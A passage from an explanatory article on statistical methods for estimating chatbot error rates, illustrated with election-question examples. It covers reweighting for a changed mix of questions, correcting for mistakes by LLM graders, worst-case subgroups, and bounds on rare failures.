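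Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for the misrouted requests. If their answers were wrong 10 percentage points more often than others, the bug would have added 0.08 points to the overall error rate at first and 1.6 points in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people would have had a much worse experience than the overall error rate implies.

Claude is available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a tester who used either service would have found almost nothing wrong.

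The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which users would notice. The third was harder to spot. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next, and server load could have made some answers worse if it pushed batches into the affected sizes.

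Anthropic's own tests did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late in the month. It deployed a routing fix on 4 September, six days after the traffic change and 30 days after the bug first appeared.

The same report states, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't verify this, but the timing of the routing bug doesn't contradict it. The bug's worst hour fell on the Sunday of a US holiday weekend, when work-related demand was presumably low. The denial covers deliberate reductions by one company in 2025, so it doesn't rule out load sometimes triggering a bug.

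Complaints about quality can have causes unrelated to traffic. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, a post on the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026), reports that Anthropic attributed a month of complaints about its programming tool Claude Code to three product changes and ruled out a capacity shortage. One change, a single line in the model's instructions, lowered its score on an evaluation by 3%.

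### Looking for daily cycles

If companies save computing power at busy times, accuracy should rise and fall with the working day. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) looked for this pattern in GPT-4o. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff gave a fixed version of the model the same physics problem ten times every three hours. They graded all 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

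The average score was 0.63, with no trend over the three months. The researchers then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular cycles, and found six statistically significant cycles. Together these accounted for about 20% of the variation between time points. The combined cycles produced a difference of 0.14 between the highest and lowest scores, or 14% of the scale.

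Such a large effect would matter for anyone comparing a test on a Tuesday morning with one on a Saturday night. But there are several reasons for caution:

- None of the six cycles lasts 24 hours. The closest are 21 and 31 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this as a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which should produce cycles of 21 and 28 hours. They attribute the mismatch with the second to the limited precision of the method.
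- Each cycle on its own was small, moving the score by less than 0.02 in either direction. The average of ten answers would typically vary by about 0.08 through chance alone.
- Some of the cycles may be due to chance. The spacing of the reported frequencies suggests that the analysis covered almost 90 of them. If the researchers applied their 5% threshold to each one separately, four or five would pass even if GPT-4o had no cycles at all.
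- The study used one model and one physics problem.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as a possible cause, but they could not vary it. They list several ways a provider could keep answers fast at busy times, such as shortening the prompt, sending the request to a compressed version of the model or choosing from a smaller vocabulary. These are known engineering techniques, but the study doesn't show that OpenAI used any of them.

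*GardenBench* (2026) reports the daily accuracy of many newer models on the same tasks over a shorter period, from 17 to 31 August 2026. Every model's accuracy fluctuated slightly from day to day, with no consistent trend. The paper interprets the fluctuations as a sign that models may improve or get worse after release, but random variation in the answers of unchanged models would also produce small daily changes.

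A tester who suspects that a service switches to a smaller model at busy times can send the same prompts many times at a quiet hour and at a busy one, then count how often each answer appears. The tester then pools all the answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the quiet and busy ones did, something in the service has probably changed. The tester would still need to grade the answers, because a different model isn't necessarily less accurate.

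### Surges that last a few days

No published experiment seems to have compared a chatbot's accuracy at a known peak in load with its accuracy in a quiet period. The available studies also use the wrong timescales for measuring the effect of an event. The shortest step in the forecasting experiment is a month, and LENS divides about a year of prompts into 12 parts. The GPT-4o study measured every three hours, but it looked for cycles that repeat over weeks, so a single busy weekend would hardly have affected its result.

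An election may not add much load to the servers. Anthropic found that election-related activity made up just over 1% of use in the weeks before the 2024 vote, so even if all of it came on top of normal traffic, the total rose by only about 1%. Traffic could be much more concentrated on election night, but over a week an election probably adds less than the everyday difference between a weekday afternoon and the middle of the night. A popular new image feature or the start of the school year seems more likely to strain a chatbot's servers.

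This makes load easier to study, since testers don't have to wait for an election. They could send a fixed set of questions at random times over several ordinary weeks and record how long each answer takes to begin. Slow responses are a rough sign of a busy server, but long questions and web searches also take time, so testers should compare answers to the same question. They would need about 2,300 independent answers from busy periods and as many from quiet ones to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 14% to 17%. They would need fewer if they compared the results question by question.

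These experiments should also use the free consumer app for at least part of the test, because a company short of capacity might protect its paying customers first, and most large tests go through the paid developer interface. Requests that time out or return an error message should have their own category, as refusals do, because the user receives no answer.

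## Carrying an error rate over to a different mix of questions

In September, a company that wants to estimate its chatbot's error rate in election week has only answers from ordinary weeks. Several statistical methods can use these to make a forecast, but each depends on something staying the same between the two periods, and an election can change it.

### Reweighting by category

The simplest method multiplies each category's ordinary error rate by the share of questions it will have during the event:

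predicted rate = Σ q′ₖ × eₖ

With the invented chatbot's ordinary error rates (4% for general questions, 10% for politics and 14% for voting), the formula gives the 4.11% calculated earlier for election week, close to the actual 4.14%. For voting alone, it predicts 700 wrong answers per million questions of all kinds, but there were actually 1,000. The formula assumes that each category's error rate stays the same, and the rate for voting had risen to 20%. The overall prediction was close only because voting questions were so rare.

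*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends similar reweighting for standard AI tests such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects but usually yields a single score. The paper suggests weighting each subject by its share of real use and publishing the results for the worst tenth of subjects separately.

Now suppose that the company measured its error rates by grading 2,000 answers drawn at random from ordinary traffic. About 1,990 of them would be general, eight political and two about voting. To make this sample resemble the election week, the company would count each voting answer five times, each political answer 2.5 times and each general answer 0.99 times. The effective sample size of weighted answers is:

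(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of answer i. The effective sample size is about 1,950, so reweighting loses almost no precision in the overall rate. But the voting error rate is still estimated from only two answers, and about one such sample in seven would contain no voting questions. A tester should therefore report the number of graded answers in each category as well as the effective sample size.

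The effective sample size falls much further when a rare category's share grows by a larger factor. If voting questions rose from 0.1% to 10% of the total, as might happen to a local newspaper's chatbot on Election Day, the same 2,000 answers would have an effective sample size of only about 185.

### Weighting individual questions

Importance weighting gives each question its own weight instead of using categories:

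w(x) = share of question x during the event / share of question x in the ordinary period

The predicted error rate is the weighted average of the grades, where a wrong answer is graded 1 and a right one 0. If a question makes up one in 1,000 ordinary questions and one in 200 during the event, each graded answer to it counts five times. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that this estimate is unbiased when the weights are exact.

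*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the underlying assumption, known as covariate shift, to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Under this assumption, inputs can become more or less common, but the same input must have the same chance of each outcome in both periods. A chatbot, for example, must be as likely to answer a given question wrongly in election week as in an ordinary week.

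Nobody knows the exact share of every possible question, so testers can train a classifier to predict which period a question came from. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of questions from both periods and gives a question an 80% chance of coming from the event, that question's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. This requires a sample of questions from the event, or from a similar past event, but no graded answers to them.

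Very large weights make the estimate unstable because a few answers dominate it. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites earlier work showing that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance. One of Shimodaira's remedies was to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10. This makes the estimate vary less but moves it toward the unweighted error rate.

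*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses importance weighting to predict a language model's score on a new programming test from its results on an old one, without running any of the new code. Programming suits the method because a correct solution normally stays correct, whereas the right answer to a question about mail ballots can change overnight.

Importance weighting did worse in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). The researchers had 13 language models grade answers to eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and programming, and state how confident they were that each answer was right. They then tried to use importance weighting to carry a correction for overconfidence or underconfidence from one task to another. This worked on artificial data with a known shift but failed on the real tasks. They traced the failure to representing the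 questions as weighted counts of words and word pairs.

According to Afrin and Shihab, a failure of estimated weights can have at least four explanations:

- the same input no longer has the same chance of a right answer;
- the new setting includes inputs that the old one lacked;
- the estimated weights are wrong;
- there is too little data.

They also prove that without labeled data from the new setting, no method can guarantee a good correction unless it makes further assumptions. For example, a court ruling that moves a deadline can make an answer wrong even though the question and answer stay the same.

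### What finer categories can fix

Some apparent changes in accuracy disappear when questions are divided into finer categories. Suppose the invented voting error rate rose from 14% to 20% only because more of the questions were about deadlines instead of polling hours. Weighting each group's error rate by its new share of the questions would then predict the 20% exactly. However, a random sample of 2,000 ordinary answers would contain, on average, fewer than one about deadlines, which is too few to estimate the error rate for that group.

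No choice of categories can correct for questions that nobody asked before the event. Their share of ordinary questions is zero, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the old and new data have nothing in common and we generally can't learn anything about the new data from the old.

A tester can still calculate a range. If a fifth of the voting questions in an event are new and the chatbot gets 14% of the others wrong, its voting error rate must be between 11.2% (if it answers every new question correctly) and 31.2% (if it gets them all wrong). To narrow the range, someone has to grade answers to the new questions.

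Fresh grades can also test whether old error rates still hold. Even if the company knew its usual error rate on voting questions exactly, it would need to grade about 290 independent answers to voting questions from election week to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20%.

Once graded answers from both periods are available, the three-step method of Cai and colleagues can separate the causes of a change. Their shared population gives each kind of question a share proportional to:

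pₖ × qₖ / (pₖ + qₖ)

Here pₖ and qₖ are its shares in the two periods. A question that is rare in either period is therefore also rare in the shared population. For the invented chatbot, voting makes up about 0.17% of the shared population, compared with 0.1% in the ordinary week and 0.5% in election week.

The overall error rate rose by 1,060 wrong answers per million. Moving from the ordinary mix to the shared one added about 170, the higher error rate on voting questions added 100, and moving from the shared mix to the election mix added 790. The last step uses the new 20% voting error rate, so it includes most of what Kitagawa's method reports as the interaction. A company that looked only at the middle step might conclude that accuracy had hardly changed. It would have to repeat the analysis for voting questions alone to find out what happened to voting answers.

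The split can help a company choose a remedy. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on data with too many people aged 25 or under. Retraining it on reweighted data raised its accuracy for the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting couldn't help, so the researchers had to add data from older people, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

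The subgroup method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* requires the analyst to choose a minimum subgroup size in advance. A minimum of 1% of all questions would exclude the hypothetical voting category even in election week.

### Sampling by category

To measure the voting error rate properly, a tester has to collect voting questions deliberately. The number of independent answers needed for a margin of error d is approximately:

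n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / d²

Estimating an error rate of 14% with a margin of three percentage points takes 514 graded answers. If 0.1% of questions are about voting, a tester who drew questions at random would have to grade about 514,000 answers to get that many about voting.

Software can do most of the searching. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of voting questions and wrongly selects 0.2% of all others. It would search about 571,000 questions and return roughly 1,650, of which 514 would concern voting. People would have to discard the rest, which is far less work than grading half a million answers. The 10% of voting questions that the classifier misses could bias the result if their unusual wording also makes them harder to answer.

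### Dividing up the grading

A tester with enough money to grade 2,000 answers has to decide how many to take from each category. The standard rule is Neyman allocation, which *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934. It assigns more answers to categories that are large or whose results vary more:

nₖ = n × q′ₖSₖ / Σ q′ⱼSⱼ

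For right-or-wrong grades, Sₖ is √(eₖ(1 − eₖ)), which is highest when half of the answers are wrong. Choosing the sample this way gives the smallest margin of error for the overall rate. The table compares this plan with a random sample and with a plan that first sets aside 514 answers for voting. Each plan uses the ordinary error rates to estimate election week's overall rate.

| Plan | General | Politics | Voting | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for the voting rate |
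|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary sample, reweighted | 1,990 | 8 | 2 | 0.91 points | Too few answers |
| Neyman allocation | 1,952 | 30 | 18 | 0.87 points | About 16 points |
| 514 answers set aside for voting | 1,463 | 23 | 514 | 1.00 points | 3 points |

Neyman allocation assigns only 18 answers to voting questions because they hardly affect the overall error rate. Setting aside 514 answers for them makes the voting error rate much more precise and the overall rate slightly less precise, which seems a good trade for anyone worried about voters.

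The rule can also account for the consequences of errors. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) gives a version that allows any weight to replace a category's share. If a tester decided that a wrong voting answer was 100 times as serious as any other, the rule would assign about 940 of the 2,000 answers to voting. Choosing a weight of 100 is a value judgment, as is treating all wrong answers as equally serious.

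Neyman allocation also requires knowing, before grading, how much the results vary within each category. A small pilot can be misleading. If the error rate on voting questions is 14%, a sample of ten voting answers will contain no errors about 22% of the time, and the rule would then assign no more voting answers for grading. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation as grades come in. The method repeatedly draws a plausible value for each category's variability, so a category with few grades can still be assigned more grading.

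Another option is to use a model's confidence to guess where results will vary, but the guess can be wrong if the model is overconfident. In one case in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, a category received five human labels instead of 25 because its scores were close to 100%, although it still contributed substantial uncertainty.

Sampling by category may make an estimate of the overall average only modestly more accurate. In experiments on language models, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that dividing questions into groups and sampling each in proportion to its size reduced squared error to about 91% of that of simple random sampling. Also accounting for each group's estimated variability reduced it to about 84%. The main benefit of sampling by category during an event is that rare categories get enough answers.

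### Scenarios for an unknown mix

In September, the company doesn't know what people will ask in November, but it can draw up several possible mixes and calculate the error rate for each. It can use past events to estimate roughly how much the mix might shift. For example, Anthropic reported that the share of election-related activity at least doubled in 2024.

Search data can add detail about timing. If searches about registration tripled in the week before a previous deadline, the company could triple the chatbot's ordinary share of registration questions in one scenario. This assumes that chatbot users respond to a deadline as searchers do, and the company could check that assumption against its own records from a primary.

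The scenarios below are invented. The overall rates use the ordinary error rate for each category, and the last two columns compare the ordinary voting rate with a higher one.

| Scenario | Politics | Voting | Overall error rate | Wrong voting answers per million at 14% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet election | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4.06% | 280 | 400 |
| Like the invented election week | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.11% | 700 | 1,000 |
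| Rush before a deadline | 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.29% | 2,800 | 4,000 |

The overall error rate barely changes, but the number of wrong voting answers differs tenfold between the first and last scenarios. In this example, not knowing how many people will ask matters more than not knowing whether the error rate is 14% or 20%. A company preparing for the deadline rush might therefore gain more from forecasting voting traffic well than from grading another few hundred answers.

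### The worst mix within a range

Scenarios can miss the mix that occurs. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) instead calculate the highest average loss in any group that makes up at least a share α of the data. For a chatbot whose error rate in each category is known, this means sorting the questions from the highest error rate to the lowest and averaging over the worst share α. With α at 1%, the invented chatbot's worst group consists of all its voting questions, all its political questions and enough general questions to fill the remaining 0.5%, and its average error rate is 7.4%.

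The same result comes from the formula:

W(α) = minimum over η of [η + average of max(μ − η, 0) / α]

Here μ is the error rate for a type of question and η is a cutoff. For the invented chatbot, the best cutoff at α = 1% is 4%, and the voting and political questions, which have error rates above the cutoff, add 3.4 points. Investors use the same calculation, called conditional value-at-risk, to estimate average losses in the worst cases.

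The formula also covers every mix in which no category's share grows by more than a factor of 1/α. If the company expects no category to grow more than fivefold, it can set α to 20%. The worst mix then has 0.5% voting questions, 2% political questions and 97.5% general questions, and its overall error rate is 4.17%. The actual election mix would have an overall error rate of 4.11% at the old category error rates, which is below this limit.

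The limit holds only if the category error rates don't rise. If the error rate on voting questions had reached 30%, the overall error rate in election week would have been 4.19%. The range also doesn't cover questions that are absent from the ordinary data, however small α is.

A company could also choose the highest error rate it would accept, then calculate how large a group of questions must be to ensure its error rate is within that limit. If the limit were 8%, any group that made up at least 0.85% of the invented chatbot's ordinary questions would be within it. Li and colleagues call this minimum size a certificate of robustness. It would not cover voting questions, which make up only 0.1% of ordinary questions and have a 14% error rate.

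In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rate for each type of question. Li and colleagues use part of the data to train a model that predicts the loss from chosen attributes. They use the rest to calculate the worst-case average, correcting for mistakes in that model's predictions. The result depends heavily on which attributes are chosen. If the attributes identified every individual question, the worst 4% of the invented chatbot's questions would be those it got wrong, with an error rate of 100%.

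Their experiments suggest that the method can find weaknesses that an average hides. For four models that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the loss in the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average.

In another test, the researchers compared four models that classified satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images up to 2013. A model called CLIP WiSE-FT did best on the worst-case measure, although another had the lowest average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was 56% accurate, compared with 51–53% for the others, and its lead was slightly larger on images from Africa. This is a single comparison, but the later images had played no part in choosing the model.

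### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All of these methods need accurate grades. Suppose a language model that grades voting answers flags 90% of the wrong ones as wrong, but also 5% of the right ones. If 140 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 126 wrong answers and 43 right ones, so the measured error rate is 16.9% instead of 14%. For general questions, where the true error rate is 4%, the measured rate is 8.4%, and more than half of the flagged answers are correct.

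If the tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, here 0.90, and specificity is the share of right answers that it accepts, here 0.95. To estimate both, people and the grader each grade a smaller set of answers, called the calibration set. For voting, the formula gives (0.169 − 0.05)/0.85, or 14%.

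*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers estimated the model's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8% from 164 pairs, then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the model was equally accurate across the whole set.

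A grader may be much less accurate in some categories than in others. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog was wrong 2.3% of the time for MovieLens films and 21.8% for Amazon products. The correction for the grader's errors failed for films, where specificity was estimated from only three examples. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

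The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Youden's J, is small. A mistake of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes 1.2 points after correction if J is 0.85, and ten points if J is 0.1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested Mistral Large as a grader of another model's exam answers and found a J of about 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. An election tester should therefore measure the grader's accuracy on voting answers instead of borrowing a value from general questions.

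### Combining machine and human grades

Prediction-powered inference uses a simpler correction. A model grades a large set of answers and people grade a small one. The tester then subtracts the average difference between machine and human grades from the machine's result:

estimated rate = machine rate in the large set − average of (machine grade − human grade) in the small set

For example, the model might flag 16.9% of 10,000 voting answers as wrong. In a separate random sample of 200, it flags 17.5%, while people find 14.5% wrong. The model's rate is 3.0 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the 10,000 answers is 16.9 − 3.0, or 13.9%. The model's mistakes don't bias this estimate as long as the sample represents the larger set.

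In the invented example, 200 human grades alone would give a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points. Adding 10,000 machine grades reduces it to about 3.9 points with the Rogan–Gladen formula and 3.4 with prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples when the human-graded and machine-graded sets come from the same population.

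Machine grades don't always help this much. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried the Rogan–Gladen formula with seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where the models had to predict which answer people preferred. None was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone with the same number of human grades. One model was accurate enough on another test, AlpacaEval. Checking a registration deadline against an official page is probably easier than predicting people's preferences, but a tester would need to measure the grader's accuracy on that task before relying on it.

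Dividing human grades by category can reduce the number needed a little further. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) assigns more human grades to large categories and to those where the gap between human and machine grades varies most. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) estimates that a similar approach can reduce the number of human reviews by up to 12.9% when a model agrees closely with people in one category and poorly in another.

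### When the calibration is out of date

An event can undermine both corrections if the human grades come from an ordinary period. Suppose the voting error rate rises to 20%, while the grader still misses the same share of wrong answers and rejects the same share of right ones. The grader reports 22%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly returns 20%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 2.9 points and returns 19.1%. The old difference no longer applies because there are now more wrong answers for the grader to miss and fewer right ones for it to reject.

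This is why Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula when the calibration set and the test set have different error rates. The advantage can be much larger than in this example. With the grader they simulated, prediction-powered inference would be off by ten percentage points if half the answers in the test set were right but only a quarter of those in the calibration set were.

But an election can also change how often the grader makes mistakes. If a court moves a deadline, a grader that still relies on the old date will accept a chatbot's outdated answer. Suppose the grader then catches 60% of wrong answers instead of 90%. If the true error rate is 20%, it will mark only 16% of answers wrong, and both corrections will give an error rate of about 13%. The company would conclude that voting answers had improved slightly since the ordinary week, even though they had become much worse.

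More human grades from the ordinary period wouldn't solve this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that, for its own correction, a larger calibration set would narrow the margin of error but would still have to represent the answers under test.

In biology, Fiedler found that using one chatbot's calibration for another could make the better chatbot look clearly worse. Comparing June with October using only June's calibration could go wrong in the same way.

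*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a direct check. People grade a fresh sample from the new setting, and the tester calculates the average difference between their grades and the corrected machine grades. If the average isn't close to zero, the old calibration no longer works. In the example above, people would find about 20% of answers wrong, while the corrected machine grades would give an error rate of 13%.

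A tester who can get human grades during the event can use them for the correction as well as the check. If people grade a random sample of the voting answers from election week, using up-to-date ground truth, prediction-powered inference does not depend on how the grader performed in June. For the invented grader at its ordinary accuracy and a 14% error rate, about 255 human grades and 10,000 machine grades would give a three-point margin. Getting that margin from human grades alone would take 514. If the grader had missed a change in the law, the company would need more human grades for the same margin, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

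## Estimating failures that are rare but serious

Some wrong answers do so much harm that even a very low rate matters. If a chatbot gives a false registration deadline in one of every 10,000 voting answers, and people ask it ten million voting questions in a month, it gives 1,000 false deadlines that month. A test of 400 answers would have a 96% chance of missing the problem.

### When a test finds no errors

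If a chatbot's true error rate is p and its answers are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than 30.

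In its second round, States United found no factual errors in 402 responses. The true error rate could still be about 0.75%, or some 7,500 wrong answers per million. If the rate were higher than that, a test of this size would find at least one error more than 95% of the time. It would take 30,000 answers without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The limit is higher for any part of the sample, such as 2.6% for the 115 responses about Pennsylvania. States United cautions that its result applies only to the questions, states and weeks it tested.

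Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. Regulators also recommend it for side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on sale, though it can make some of them look more common than they are. The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate, so it would be wrong to conclude that 0.75% of the chatbots' answers contained errors.

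*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. At least 79 of States United's responses were only lists of links, which left almost nothing to check. Excluding those responses raises the limit to 0.93%.

### Repeated questions and shared mistakes

The rule of three also assumes that each answer provides new information. States United's list contains only 32 to 34 different questions, depending on which offices each state elects, so its researchers asked each one about a dozen times. If ChatGPT has given the right date for Michigan's primary once, it will probably do so again, so a second correct answer adds little information.

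Suppose a tester asks 40 questions ten times each and finds no errors. The effective sample size is approximately:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number of answers per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.8 and few answers are wrong overall, a chatbot that gets a question wrong once has about an 80% chance of getting it wrong again. The 400 answers then carry about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.75% to about 6%.

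A tester who finds no errors can't estimate the correlation from that test and has to use other data. For *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) collected five answers to each of 5,694 safety-test prompts from two small open models. One of them, a Qwen model, gave an unsafe answer 7.5% of the time. If every prompt had been equally risky, about 1,840 of them would have produced at least one unsafe answer, but only 771 did. The beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered results, matches that number when the correlation is about 0.6. With this value, the limit in the example would still be nearly 5%, but the correlation for voting questions could be quite different.

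When Broadwater and Broadwater collected 150 answers to each prompt in a separate run, Qwen's overall failure rate was almost the same, at 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first run, 16% failed at least once in the second. A test with only a few answers per prompt can therefore miss many prompts that sometimes fail.

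Errors that many people share can also do more harm than scattered ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 out of a million voting answers wrong. If the errors fall at random, someone who asks again will almost certainly get a correct answer. But if all 1,000 are the same false deadline, given to everyone who asks about it in one state, asking again, or having a friend ask, will produce the same date and seem to confirm it. If enough voters miss the deadline, that could affect a close local race. Checking with another chatbot may not reveal the error either, since five of the six in ISD's test gave the same outdated limit for fixing a ballot signature in Arizona.

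A shared error is also easy to miss. A test of three states chosen at random has a 94% chance of leaving out the affected state, no matter how often it repeats each question. But once someone finds the error, a single correction can fix it for everyone.

### False alarms

When failures are rare, most of the answers a grader flags may be correct. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a serious failure, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Out of a million answers, the grader would produce:

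| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 90 | 10 |
| Good answers | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or 0.9%. The grader reports a failure rate of 1.01%, about 100 times the true rate.

The usual correction for grader error recovers the true failure rate only if the tester knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the tester assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% but it is really 1.1%, a true failure rate of 0.01% is corrected to 0.12%, which is 12 times too high. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.9%, the corrected failure rate is negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million answers known to be good.

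*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method for cases where the tester knows the grader's accuracy only within a range. In this example, if the false-alarm rate could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, the grader's report alone would be compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 0.57%.

A second check of the flagged answers helps more. If another grader were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag 81 of the failures and about 100 of the good answers, few enough for people to read. But two graders that rely on the same outdated web page will make the same mistakes. Missed failures are also hard to find. To confirm that at most one in 100,000 unflagged answers is a failure, people would have to read about 300,000 of them without finding any.

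Grading software's accuracy in a small check can be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. In the Broadwater study, one author graded 200 answers without seeing the software's labels. The software caught 76.0% of the failures, and 81.1% of its flags were right. These figures imply that nearly half of the 200 answers were failures and that the software flagged about 16% of the good ones. But it flagged only 0.63% of all answers from the study's other model, Gemma, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 0.6%. The 200 answers were probably harder to judge than most.

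### Sampling where failures are likely

A tester can find more failures by grading more of the answers that seem risky, then giving each one less weight. If answer i had a chance πᵢ of being in the sample, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of answers in the collection, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. An answer with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* proves that this estimate is right on average when a tester divides questions into groups and randomly samples at least one from each, regardless of how the questions are divided or how many are sampled from each group.

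A method that is right on average can still produce a single estimate that is far off. Suppose a million answers about voting include 100 serious failures. Software flags 20,000 of the answers as risky, including 80 of the failures. People can grade 5,000 answers in total.

A simple random sample of 5,000 answers would contain half a failure on average and none 61% of the time. If people instead grade 4,000 risky answers and 1,000 others, they will find about 16 failures in the risky group. Each counts as five, so the estimate is about 80 per million. They also have a 2% chance of finding one of the 20 failures among the other 980,000 answers. That failure would count as 980 and raise the estimate to about 1,060.

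For the overall rate, the standard deviation is about 140 failures per million in both plans, so oversampling does not make this estimate more precise. For the risky group alone, it is only 18. If people graded 1,100 risky answers and 3,900 others, the standard deviation for the overall rate would fall to about 80. A tester should therefore decide in advance whether to measure all failures or only those in the risky group.

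Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a system that has used this approach daily for over a year to measure content that breaks a platform's rules. The system samples more of the content that looks risky or gets many views, has a language model label it, and reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It estimates the share of views that went to prohibited content, so posts with more views count more. The actual rates are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the system handles very rare violations.

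When some answers are much more likely to be selected than others, a tester can divide by the sum of the weights instead of N. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this version, called the Hájek estimator, because it is more stable.

Small pilots can mislead even at ordinary error rates, and they help even less when failures are rare. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) starts with ten answers per category and adds half an error and half a correct answer to each category's tally. A category with no errors in the pilot therefore gets an estimated error rate of 4.5% instead of zero. But a category that fails once in 100 answers would usually get the same estimate as one that fails once in 10,000. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that sampling decisions based on a small pilot can be less efficient than sampling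 every category equally. *TS-Neyman* recommends a minimum number of answers for every category.

Testers can also use earlier failures to choose which prompts to test next. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the results of their five-answer run and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. An election tester who finds a wrong answer about one state's signature rules could then check the same question for other states.

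### Forecasting the worst question

A company may test an AI on 1,000 questions and then receive millions. Even if people ask the same kinds of questions, some will be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of failure on each test question and uses the highest of these chances to predict how risky the worst question will be in a much larger set.

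The method works as follows:

1. Estimate each question's failure probability p by asking it many times. If the model's internal probabilities are available, the tester can instead read off the probability of one particular bad answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log S(ψ) = aψ + b. Here S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ.
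4. Extend the line to the point where only one question in n scores higher, which is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
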